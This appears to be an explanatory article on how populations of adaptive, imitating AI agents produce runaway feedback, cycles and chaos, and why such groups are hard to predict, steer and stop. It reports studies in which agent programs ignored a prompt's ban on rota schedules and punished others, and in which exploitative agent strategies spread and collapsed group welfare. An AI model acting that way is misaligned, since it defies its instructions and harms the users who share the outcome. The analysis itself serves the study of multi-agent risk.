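# Populations of AI agents that adapt to and copy one another: how group behaviour arises and why it is hard to control

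## Populations of adaptive AI systems, and what controlling one means

Many AI systems now set prices, trade shares, drive taxis and write software without a person approving each step, and they increasingly react to the work of other AI systems. When their choices affect one another, the group can end up in a state that nobody designed it to reach and none of the owners wanted. Computer scientists study such groups as multi-agent systems. The safety question is whether understanding and managing each system is enough to understand and manage the group.

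In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics, and each apparently let a program set its price. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the page for a week. According to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, he found that once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

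Each rule makes sense by itself. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a per cent can win the sale. Charging 27 per cent more suits a shop that has good ratings but no copy in stock, because it would have to buy the rival's copy to resell it. This was the favoured guess at the time. Against a rival who stays at $40, profnath's program would set a price of $39.93 and bordeebook's would set $50.82, and a tester would pass both. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 every day. At the end of the first day on which Eisen watched closely, the higher price was $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that rate give $23.7 million, and *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) recorded a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Then profnath noticed and cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook's price promptly became $134.97, which is 1.27 times as much, and by 23 April the book cost $237.19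 and its price was rising again.

### Agents, and how they adapt

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions to carry out a task. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and use additional code to turn the model's output into actions. A *population* is a set of agents, such as the two book programs, whose choices affect one another, whether or not they share an owner or a goal.

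*Adaptation* is any change in an agent's behaviour in response to experience. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), includes adaptation in its definition of an agent: agents act, observe the effect and adjust how they act. The book programs hardly qualify by that standard, since they changed their prices but never their rules. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, that with fixed agents only the actions and the surroundings vary over time, while with adaptive agents the strategies vary as well. Adaptive agents are therefore harder to predict, because their rules may change after an observer has worked them out.

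Populations of AI agents adapt in three ways. First, training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that behaviour with a better score becomes more likely. Training a large language model is expensive, and a developer decides when it happens. Second, new text in an agent's memory or context can change its behaviour within minutes without changing the model, because a language-model agent acts on the text in front of it, including its instructions, its notes from earlier work and messages from other agents. A test before release cannot cover all the text that an agent will later collect. Third, owners and users replace agents that do badly with ones that do better. This shifts the population's average behaviour even if no individual agent changes, much as a species changes while each animal keeps the genes it was born with.

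Agents also affect one another in two ways. An agent can respond to what others do, as profnath's program responded to bordeebook's price without adopting its pricing rule. It can also imitate others, adopting a behaviour because they show it or do well with it. Responding can make agents behave differently from one another, as when a driver sees a full road and takes the other one. Imitation makes them alike, which exposes the population to *correlated failure*, where many agents make the same mistake at once. Language-model agents can imitate one another without any mechanism built for it, because one agent's output enters another's context and the second continues the pattern.

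### Amplifying and damping feedback

In a *feedback loop*, agents' choices change what agents later see, which changes their later choices. The loop can amplify or damp a deviation. The booksellers' loop amplifies it, so a price of $100 becomes $127 after one full round, $161, $204 and $259 in the next three rounds, and about $1,078 after ten.

Suppose instead that each program set its price halfway between $50 and the rival's latest price. If both prices were $50, they would stay the same. If a typing error changed one to $82, the rival would set its price at $66, and the following prices would be $58, $54, $52 and $51. The $32 error would halve at each step until it was too small to notice.

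Each pass round a feedback loop multiplies a deviation by a factor *g*. After *n* passes, a deviation *d* becomes *d* × *g*ⁿ, which grows exponentially when *g* is above 1 and dies out when *g* is between 0 and 1. A negative factor makes the deviation switch direction on each pass, as when drivers leave a jammed road and jam the empty one. Real populations seldom have a constant factor. For example, a loop may amplify small deviations but damp large ones.

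For the booksellers, *g* is the product of both multipliers, so amplification depended on the two programs together, and neither seller could calculate *g* from its own program alone. If profnath had undercut bordeebook by 22 per cent, the factor would have been 0.78 × 1.270589, or about 0.99, and the price would have fallen slowly, even with bordeebook's program unchanged.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

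Theorists describe what agents adapt towards by giving each agent a *payoff*, a number for how well it did, such as profit, score or speed of service. For example, suppose two delivery robots work in a hospital with a north and a south corridor. A robot alone in a corridor makes three deliveries an hour. If both robots use the same corridor, they block each other and each makes one delivery an hour. The first number in each cell is the first robot's payoff.

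| | Second robot: north | Second robot: south |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot: north** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **First robot: south** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria in which neither robot chooses at random: the first robot chooses north and the second south, or the reverse. In either case, a robot that switches alone drops from three deliveries to one.

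The robots may never settle into separate corridors. If both start in the north corridor, and each chooses for the next hour the corridor the other has not just used, both move south and block each other again. An hour later both move back north. They can repeat this forever at one delivery an hour, although each robot's rule would work perfectly if the other stayed where it was. If only one robot may switch in any hour, a single move puts them in separate corridors. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists the order of turns among the features that a designer of agent populations can choose, along with who sees whose output and what agents remember.

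Learning does not remove the difficulty. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Under modest conditions, a single agent using it will learn the best way to act. But when several agents with partly opposed interests use it, their behaviour can cycle without settling.

An equilibrium can leave all the participants worse off than another outcome would. Suppose two shops each earn 10 if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge a low one, but a shop that undercuts alone earns 12 and leaves its rival with 2. The only equilibrium is for both shops to charge the low price, though both would earn more at the high one. Shoppers prefer the low price, so whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on whose interests are considered.

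*Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a critique of simulated societies, objects to using payoffs for language models at all. It grants that such agents form conventions and pass on cascades, but argues that they have nothing at stake, and that cooperation and defection exist only where an agent could do better for itself by acting against the group. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about human societies from chatbots. It is less serious for the study of AI populations, because a payoff can shape a population through training, or through users who abandon the agent with the worse score, even if the agents don't care about the payoff.

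### Four risk factors

The survey by Hammond and colleagues divides the failures of AI populations into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. The survey also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, four of which relate directly to adaptation and imitation.

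*Selection pressures* determine which behaviours persist. The survey describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which copies of one language model played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude kept cooperation at around 80 to 90 per cent. GPT-4 populations started near 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60 per cent. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, had similar capabilities at the outset, so a capability test would not have distinguished these populations.

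*Destabilising dynamics* are problems that arise when agents adjust to one another: runaway feedback loops, cycles like the robots', chaos and tipping points. In chaos, tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Past a tipping point, a small push moves the whole group to a different stable state.

*Network effects* depend on who is connected to whom. In a demonstration by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. Its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Errors can build up this way even when no single rewrite looks alarming. Network effects also include the risk that thousands of agents running on a few similar models will share the same blind spots.

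*Emergent agency* is the most speculative of the four. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, and "building a mound" predicts what the colony does even if it describes no individual termite. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' politics, though each one only filters posts or raises engagement. They knew of no real case with advanced agents that posed an obvious risk. Theory is also at an early stage, as *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) starts from the question of when it makes sense to treat a group as one agent.

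A list of this kind helps engineers know what to look for. Pierucci and colleagues object that it does not show which rules of interaction are sufficient to produce a given failure, or whether a modest change to those rules would prevent it. They propose building a population from explicit rules, checking whether the failure appears, and varying one rule at a time.

### The word "emergent"

Researchers disagree over the word *emergent* partly because they use it for different things. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) applied it to abilities that large models have, that small ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small models' scores. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), cite three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) scored 1 per cent, one with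 13 billion scored 8 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Critics replied that such jumps can be an artefact of the scoring, because all-or-nothing scores hide gradual progress. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), still found a threshold with continuous scores when they compared models by their training error. Krakauer and colleagues think most of this has little to do with emergence. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system of many parts can be described in a new and shorter way that still predicts what it does. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how a river flows without tracking its molecules. Emergence in this sense does not have to be sudden. For populations of agents, a more modest definition is enough. *Emergent behaviour* is a pattern of the whole group that nobody designed any member to produce and that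 a test of one member alone does not show.

In this sense emergence is common and often harmless, but it can be hard to establish. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that when language-model agents converge on a norm, they may have worked it out between them or simply retrieved it from their training data. One way to look for real group structure is to test whether agents' combined choices carry information that their separate choices do not. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) applied this statistical test to a guessing game in which agents could not talk and received only minimal feedback about the group. When the prompt gave agents individual personas and told them to think about what others might do, they became more coordinated and began to complement one another.

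### Predicting, steering and stopping

*Controlling* a system means predicting what it will do, steering it towards a chosen outcome, and stopping it. The owner of a single agent predicts its behaviour by running it on many test cases, steers it by changing its instructions or training, and stops it by cutting off its access if things go wrong. None of this is easy with current models, but one party can do all of it.

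A single owner keeps much of that power over a population too, as Waymo did with its robotaxis during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo had designed the cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops and occasionally to request a confirmation before going on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on streets that the outage had already overwhelmed. The same precaution had worked in smaller outages, but that success did not predict what would happen when a large part of the fleet met the same problem at once. Waymo could still act on every car. It paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, returned them to their depots in waves and began changing the software across the fleet. Even so, the legal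 scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each vehicle as if it were independent.

When a population of agents has several owners, each owner controls less of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none can act on the whole population alone. In the third, agents meet in open environments such as the public internet, where there is no central authority and many of the available controls belong to no one in particular.

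Group behaviour is harder to predict because an owner can test its own agents but may not know how many others they will meet, which models those others run on or what they have in memory. Safety also need not *compose*, meaning that a group can be unsafe even if each member is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks deployers to test for behaviour that arises between agents, even when each agent has passed its own evaluation. Large numbers sometimes make prediction easier, however. Krakauer and colleagues point out that economists can forecast recessions, imperfectly, from a few aggregate figures without tracking every person. A population of agents might likewise be predictable on average even if its individual members are not.

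To steer a mixed population, an operator can change its own agents and hope the rest respond well, or change the rules under which all of them interact. Many mathematical models of this assume a smooth response, in which slightly stronger incentives bring slightly better behaviour. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested populations of language-model agents for this response and found it in none of them. Other populations may still respond smoothly, but a regulator who plans to strengthen incentives gradually and watch the effect cannot assume so.

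The owner of one agent among thousands can usually withdraw only that agent, and the loop may continue through the others. Either bookseller could have ended their loop by switching off its own program, because only two programs were involved. When profnath reset the price, it apparently left its program running, so the cause remained. Anyone who knew both multipliers could easily have predicted the prices, but it took an outsider with a web browser to work out what the multipliers were. Waymo could stop its fleet but had not foreseen that it would need to.

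## Agents that copy whoever is doing better: a model of two servers

Suppose a very large number of agents send jobs to two identical servers, A and B, and each server slows down as more agents use it. When a share *x* of the agents uses A, a job takes *x* seconds there and 1 − *x* seconds on B. The average delay is lowest, at half a second per job, when the agents split evenly. The even split is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only split at which no agent can gain by switching servers on its own.

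Each agent chooses its own server by picking another agent at random and comparing delays. If the other agent's delay is shorter, the first agent switches to that agent's server with a probability proportional to the time it would save. Economists call this rule *pairwise proportional imitation*. An agent needs to know only its own delay and one other agent's, not how many agents there are or how load affects speed. A single agent tested among others that never switched would find the faster server and stay there.

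### From one agent's rule to the next step of the group

Take the case where A is less busy, so that *x* is below 1/2. A job on A then saves (1 − *x*) − *x* = 1 − 2*x* seconds. An agent on B happens to look at a user of A with probability *x*, and copies that user with probability *k*(1 − 2*x*), where *k* is the strength of the response. Agents on B make up a share 1 − *x* of the population, so in one round of looking the share that moves from B to A is

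(1 − *x*) · *x* · *k*(1 − 2*x*).

If A is the busier server, the expression turns negative and gives the flow in the other direction. If a step contains *T* rounds at this rate, the share on A at the next step is

*x*ₙₑₓₜ = *x* + *s* · *x*(1 − *x*)(1/2 − *x*), where *s* = 2*kT*.

The number *s* therefore combines how strongly agents respond with how long they keep responding before new load figures arrive. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, neither can *k*, and *s* is at most 2 if each agent checks the loads once per step. *s* can be higher only if a step represents a longer period, in which agents keep switching based on load figures that were right only at the start.

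The factor *x*(1 − *x*) comes from the copying. When nearly all agents use the same server, there are few agents on the other one to copy, so the population shifts slowly even though the other server is almost empty. If every agent is on A, no agent ever switches to B.

### Settling, swinging and chaos

The table shows the share on A over time, starting from 0.300, for three values of *s*. The last column repeats the third case, starting from 0.301.

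| Step | *s* = 4 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 16 | *s* = 16, other start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.468 | 0.720 | 0.972 | 0.971 |
| 2 | 0.4999 | 0.276 | 0.766 | 0.758 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.246 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.9998 | 0.477 |

The deviation from the even split, *d* = *x* − 1/2, explains all three. Since *x*(1 − *x*) equals 1/4 − *d*², the formula becomes

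*d*ₙₑₓₜ = *d* · [1 − *s*(1/4 − *d*²)].

Close to the even split, *d*² is negligible and each step multiplies the deviation by *g* = 1 − *s*/4, the same *g* that determined whether the booksellers' prices ran away. The deviation shrinks if *g* is between −1 and 1, which means *s* must be below 8. When *s* is below 4, the agents approach the even split from one side. Between 4 and 8 they overshoot, but by less each time. Above 8 each overshoot is larger than the last. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) proves that for *s* up to 8 the population reaches the even split from any start with some agents on each server, not only from nearby ones.

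With *s* = 10, the multiplier near the middle is −1.5, so small deviations from the even split grow. The multiplier shrinks in size as *d*² grows, and reaches −1 when *d* = √(1/4 − 2/10), or about 0.224. At that point the swings stop growing, and the share alternates between 0.276 and 0.724. A job then takes 0.6 seconds on average, 20 per cent longer than at the even split, even though every agent is still following a rule that moves it towards faster service.

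From *s* = 12 upwards this cycle gives way to lopsided ones, then at about 12.9 to cycles of four steps, and further doublings lead to chaos. At *s* = 16 the formula simplifies to *x*(3 − 4*x*)². If we write *x* as sin²*θ*, the triple-angle formula from school trigonometry shows that each step simply triples the angle *θ*. An error in the angle triples too, so errors in the share grow about threefold a step on average. The two starts in the table differ by one agent in a thousand, and after six steps one population has almost everyone on A while the other is nearly balanced. Measuring the opening share a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about six steps. (Beyond 16 the formula breaks down, because it would sometimes move more agents off a server than the server has.)

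### How much depends on the long steps

The formula keeps agents switching at the opening rate for the whole period. That is a strong assumption when the period is long. Suppose that the load figures are out of date but agents can see which server the others are using right now. Copying then speeds up as examples spread, and the next share works out as

*x*ₙₑₓₜ = *x* / [*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*s*(*x* − 1/2))].

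Machine-learning researchers know this formula as exponential or multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule in which agents shift probability towards options with a better record, without copying anyone. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) proves that with two equal routes the limit is again 8. Above it, though, almost every starting point leads to a two-step cycle, however large *s* becomes, so identical servers never produce chaos under this rule.

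At *s* = 16 the cycle runs between about 2 and 98 per cent, and a job takes 0.96 seconds on average, close to the worst possible value of 1. The chaotic version averages 0.75 seconds. Even if an operator could predict the cycle perfectly, the second server would be nearly useless. Chaos returns when the servers differ. Chotibut and colleagues show that if the equilibrium is not 50–50, a large enough *s* makes exponential weights chaotic.

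Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare both rules with a biological model in which each type multiplies in proportion to its success. In that model, the same game settles however long the periods are. When periods are very short, all three models become the same smooth equation, which always leads to equilibrium in this game. So the overshoot comes from combining long periods with learning or imitation, and a modeller who starts from the smooth equation will miss it.

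### Imitation in discrete time

In *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) study games with two options, each of which becomes less attractive as more agents choose it. They prove that when the equilibrium is an even split, every imitation rule that treats the two options symmetrically becomes chaotic if the period is long enough. Their model also holds the switching rate at its starting value, so the result covers the first formula above but not exponential weights.

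The result is weaker for uneven equilibria. In any such game, the agents' behaviour can become chaotic if they respond with suitably different strengths when moving from A to B and from B to A. So some rule close to proportional imitation leads to chaos, but not necessarily every such rule. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that plain proportional imitation always settles if the equilibrium puts less than a third or more than two thirds of the agents on one server. They prove chaos only for equilibria that put between roughly 44 and 56 per cent of the agents on one server.

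Both papers use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starts such that any two of them come arbitrarily close and then drift apart, infinitely often. An uncountable set can still be so thin that a random start almost never hits it, so a population can be proved chaotic even if it almost always settles. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski make this point and simulate a case, with an equilibrium of 25 per cent, in which some starts lead to the equilibrium and others to lasting chaos under the same rule and the same period. With equal servers at *s* = 16, chaos is not confined to a thin set of starts, because tripling the angle separates almost any two starts.

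Agents that compare the options directly, without looking at what others chose, can also behave chaotically. The same paper constructs rules of this kind that produce chaos, although it acknowledges that some of them look artificial.

### More players, and players who cannot see each other's aims

The model above is narrow because it has only two servers and one rule. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) studies games in which a computer randomly draws a payoff for every combination of actions, then keeps those payoffs fixed while *p* players learn by experience. Each player keeps a score for each action, forgets a fraction *α* of the old score every round, and favours high-scoring actions with an intensity *β*. At low *β* a player chooses almost at random, and as *β* rises it comes to choose the action with the best score nearly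 every time.

When the players' payoffs are unrelated to one another, learning settles on a unique outcome only if

*α*/*β* > √(e(*p* − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so larger groups have to forget faster or respond more weakly to reach it. Below the threshold, players with opposed interests mostly end up in chaos, while players with shared interests settle into one of many stable outcomes, and which one depends on where they started.

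The threshold comes from a calculation for games with infinitely many actions. Simulations support it for two players with 50 actions each. But a game with ten players and ten actions each has a hundred billion payoffs, so the researchers could simulate no more than five players with four actions each, and those games settled more often than the calculation predicts. The 2026 paper *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* reaches a similar conclusion for many players with only two actions each. Both studies use random payoffs, and there is no reason to think that real tasks have payoffs like these. The server game has far more structure, and at low *s* it settles with any number of agents.

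The number of agents also matters because, as Chotibut and colleagues point out, the effective step grows in proportion to total demand when delay depends on the absolute load. A rule that gives *s* = 5 in a pilot gives *s* = 10 when twice as many agents use the same servers, even though the agents themselves have not changed.

Sanders and colleagues also found that turbulence comes in clusters. Payoffs stay fairly steady for long stretches and then vary wildly for a while. An operator who watches the population only during a calm stretch may wrongly conclude that it is stable.

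Learning may fail to reach equilibrium even when the steps are short and there is only one equilibrium. The classic paper *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth, *uncoupled* learning rule leads to the Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if an agent may react to everyone's current behaviour and to its own payoffs, but not to the other agents' payoffs. Almost any realistic rule is uncoupled, since agents seldom know what the others are trying to achieve.

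One of their examples has three players in a ring with two actions each, where each player wants to differ from the next. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with equal odds. Suppose player 1 drifts to 51–49 while the others stay at 50–50. Changing only player 3's payoffs slightly can make this the equilibrium. In that changed game, a rule that always finds equilibria must leave player 1 where it is. Player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs, so it can't tell the two games apart and must stay put in the original game too. The same holds for the others, so no player corrects its own drift. The growth rates of small deviations then add up to zero, but they would all have to be negative for the group to return to equilibrium.

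The theorem shows only that no uncoupled rule works in every game, and Hart and Mas-Colell list families of games in which such rules do converge. The server game belongs to one of these families, so the theorem does not explain its swings at *s* = 10, which come from the long steps. A later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that when a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, agents can reach one by experimenting at random and remembering the last two periods. This result does not cover the ring of three, which has no such equilibrium.

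### Slowing the agents down

Restoring the even split requires bringing *s* below 8, by weakening the response or publishing load figures more often. *Load Balancing with Network Latencies via Distributed Gradient Descent*, a 2025 paper, examines a similar problem by comparing ways of spreading requests over computers when load information arrives late. Three common policies, including one that always picks the computer with the lowest delay, reacted too strongly to old figures and oscillated. The paper's own method converged when its steps were small, but took longer.

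The same trade-off appears in the model. At *s* = 4, a deviation almost disappears in two steps. At *s* = 0.4, each step removes only a tenth of it, so halving it takes about seven steps. If demand shifts faster than that, cautious agents will always be correcting an imbalance that has since changed.

Near the even split, the dynamics depend on the average *s* over all agents, so the number of agents that must slow down depends on how far that average has to fall. If some agents stop switching altogether, with half of them on each server, they must make up a fifth of the population to lower the average from 10 to 8, and half of the population to lower it from 16 to 8. An owner with a tenth of the agents can lower the average only from 10 to 9, even by freezing all of them. The owner also has little reason to do this, because while the load is uneven, a quick agent gets to the faster server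 before a slow one.

Whoever sets the limit needs to know *s*. If the agents follow this rule, the operator of both servers can calculate it from two successive load readings. For example, if the load moves from 0.30 to 0.72, the change is 0.42, and dividing by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 gives 10. The owner of a few agents sees only their delays, and so would find *s* harder to estimate. The estimate also no longer holds once more agents arrive.

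The operator could instead stop all switching for a while, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. In the model, this achieves little by itself, because *s* stays the same and the cycle resumes afterwards. Even if the operator uses the pause to balance the servers almost perfectly, at *s* = 10 an error of a tenth of a percentage point grows to more than five points after ten steps.

Variety in the agents' strategies is a more promising remedy. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures*, a 2020 paper, models senders who choose between two network paths. If all of them greedily take the path that looks less loaded, any delay in the load information causes oscillation, and older information makes the swings larger and longer. When senders use different strategies, the system may become stable, but the operator still needs a way to get them to differ.

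### Forgetting as a remedy

The formula of Sanders and colleagues suggests making agents forget faster. For the two servers that turns out to be a poor way to restore the even split. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, add forgetting to exponential weights, so that agents discount their past record by a fraction *σ* every round. With equal servers the multiplier near the even split becomes

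*g* = 1 − *σ* − *s*/4.

Memory of past rounds acts as inertia that partly cancels the overshoot, so forgetting lowers the stability limit from 8 to 4(2 − *σ*). The limit is 6 when agents discount half of the past and 4 when they remember only the latest round. Sanders and colleagues found the opposite because they worked in the limit of very small updates, where no single step can overshoot.

Forgetting helps against chaos. When the equilibrium is a 40–60 split, the behaviour of agents with perfect memory becomes chaotic as their response strengthens. With *σ* = 0.25, chaos starts only at a much stronger response, and with *σ* = 0.5, the agents at worst fall into a two-step cycle. If the servers differ more, so that the equilibrium puts less than a third of the agents on one of them, chaos still occurs even at *σ* = 0.5. Forgetting also limits the operator, who can always restore stability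 by changing the servers' speeds if agents have perfect memory, however strongly they respond, but cannot do so with any forgetting once the response is strong enough.

### Whether averages stay predictable

An operator may rarely need to know the exact path if the averages are predictable, and for the servers at *s* = 16 they are. Repeatedly tripling the angle spreads its values evenly over the circle in the long run, from almost any start. The populations that began at 0.300 and 0.301 therefore soon follow different paths but have the same long-run statistics. Half of all jobs go to A, the average delay is 0.75 seconds, and about 41 per cent of the time one server carries more than nine tenths of the agents.

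Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, develop this reply for exponential weights. They look for the long-run distribution that typical starting points lead to, and use it to calculate the average payoff, the total cost and the agents' regret, meaning how much worse they did than with the best single choice in hindsight. Chotibut and colleagues had already proved that, under exponential weights, the average load on each server exactly equals its equilibrium load, whether or not the dynamics are chaotic.

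That guarantee does not carry over to imitation. At *s* = 12.5 the copying agents end up in one of two cycles, each two steps long. A start at 0.3 leads to a cycle that alternates between 0.263 and 0.837, so A carries 55 per cent of the load on average. A start at 0.7 leads to the mirror image, in which A carries 45 per cent. Only the start differs, so a forecaster who does not know it cannot say which server will be busier on average. Exponential weights can also have more than one long-run distribution, in which case average costs depend on the start.

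Average load is also a poor predictor of average delay. At *s* = 10 the average share on A is exactly one half, and at that load a job would take 0.5 seconds. The actual average delay is 0.6 seconds, because at any moment more agents are on the crowded server than on the quiet one. Bielawski and colleagues prove more generally that when a quantity rises ever more steeply on either side of equilibrium, its average over the swings is at least its equilibrium value, and usually higher.

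All these averages assume that agents keep the same rule for a long time. If agents learn to respond faster, or the population grows on the same hardware, *s* changes and so does the distribution. Some failures also depend on a single bad step. If a server crashes above 95 per cent load, it crashes on the first step with *s* = 16 and a start at 0.3.

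## Users who switch to the most successful AI assistant

In the server model, the agents copied one another. Users can also cause copying by switching to an assistant that serves someone else better than their own serves them. Successful assistants then spread even if none of them learns anything.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how far replacement alone can change a population. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions, answered arithmetic questions for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the payment rule. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. A second market ignored mistakes but charged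 for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because the surviving instructions were to skip the working, and the model seldom gets such sums right without it. In a control run that replaced agents at random, accuracy if anything rose, so the rewording cannot explain the fall.

### A public good shared by ten users

Suppose ten users each have an assistant that decides whether to put 1 unit into a common pool. The pool triples, and all ten users get an equal share, including *free-riders*, whose assistants put nothing in. Economists call this a *public goods game*. If *m* assistants contribute, every user receives 0.3*m* units, and each contributor has put in 1 unit.

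| Contributors | A contributor nets | A free-rider nets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A free-rider is always 1 unit ahead of a contributor in the same group, so a user who copies someone better off can only switch from contributing to free-riding. Each switch raises that user's payoff by 0.7 and lowers the combined payoff of the other nine by 2.7. Once nobody contributes, everyone nets 0, whereas each user would net 2 if everyone contributed.

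Free-riding keeps its advantage however many users adopt it, whereas a server loses its advantage as it gets crowded, so nothing pushes the population back from free-riding. This makes the population's final state easy to predict but hard to change.

### Simulating hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this process with six language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. They asked each model for "collective" strategies and for "exploitative" ones (called "selfish" in a later version of the study). They did not define these words because ordinary users would give similarly vague directions. For each instruction, each model described 512 strategies in plain language and then turned them into programs.

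Language models often play badly when they have to choose one move at a time, and may fail to detect an opponent that mirrors them. Writing a program to choose the moves lets them plan at a higher level. A developer can also inspect the program before release, and running it requires no further calls to the model, which made it possible to simulate hundreds of agents. However, the programs can't communicate with one another.

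The programs played three games of 20 rounds, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect. One was a public goods game like the one above, with a multiplier of 2. In the *collective risk dilemma*, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 extra unit. In the third game, the agents share a resource such as a fishery. If they all fish with restraint, half the stock remains and grows back completely by the next round, but if they all fish intensively even once, the stock never recovers. Each agent earns 40 units over the whole game if all fish with restraint, and 4 if all fish intensively.

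Willis and colleagues first ran each program against every possible pattern of cooperation by its opponents in a short four-player game. The instruction made the most difference to Claude's and Gemini's programs and hardly any to Mistral's. In the public goods game, Claude's exploitative programs were nearly identical and almost always defected, but its collective programs varied widely.

The second analysis mixed collective and exploitative programs from the same model in groups of 4 to 256. In the public goods game, DeepSeek's programs did well even when all of them were exploitative, while Claude's exploitative programs earned the minimum. In the fishery, when all the programs were collective, only Claude's achieved the best possible result at every group size. When most of the programs were exploitative, Claude, Gemini and GPT did worse in the fishery than Llama and Mistral. This is weaker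 evidence against the more capable models than it seems, because Llama and Mistral barely responded to the instruction to exploit.

GPT's programs failed badly in the collective risk dilemma in groups of 16 or more. Some followed a rota in which players in even-numbered places contributed in even-numbered rounds, although the prompt had ruled out such schedules. The other programs had no information about the rota, and the programs that followed it defected to punish them. A reviewer reading one of these programs might well have approved it as a fair way to share the work.

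The third analysis added the users, starting with 512 divided evenly among the twelve combinations of model and instruction. In every generation, each user played four games in groups of 4 or 64. The 64 most successful users kept their programs, and the rest copied the model and instruction of another user, usually one with a higher payoff. One in ten of these choices then changed at random. A run ended when one combination reached 75 per cent of the population, or after 200 generations. The table gives the most common combination at the end of 100 runs, and the final population's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

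| Game | Group size | Most common at the end | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Claude, exploitative (all runs) | 20% |
| Public goods | 64 | Claude, exploitative (all runs) | 12% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Claude or GPT, exploitative (half the runs each) | 52% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Claude, exploitative (all runs) | 20% |
| Fishery | 4 | Gemini, collective (91% of runs) | 73% |
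| Fishery | 64 | Claude, exploitative (98% of runs) | 5% |

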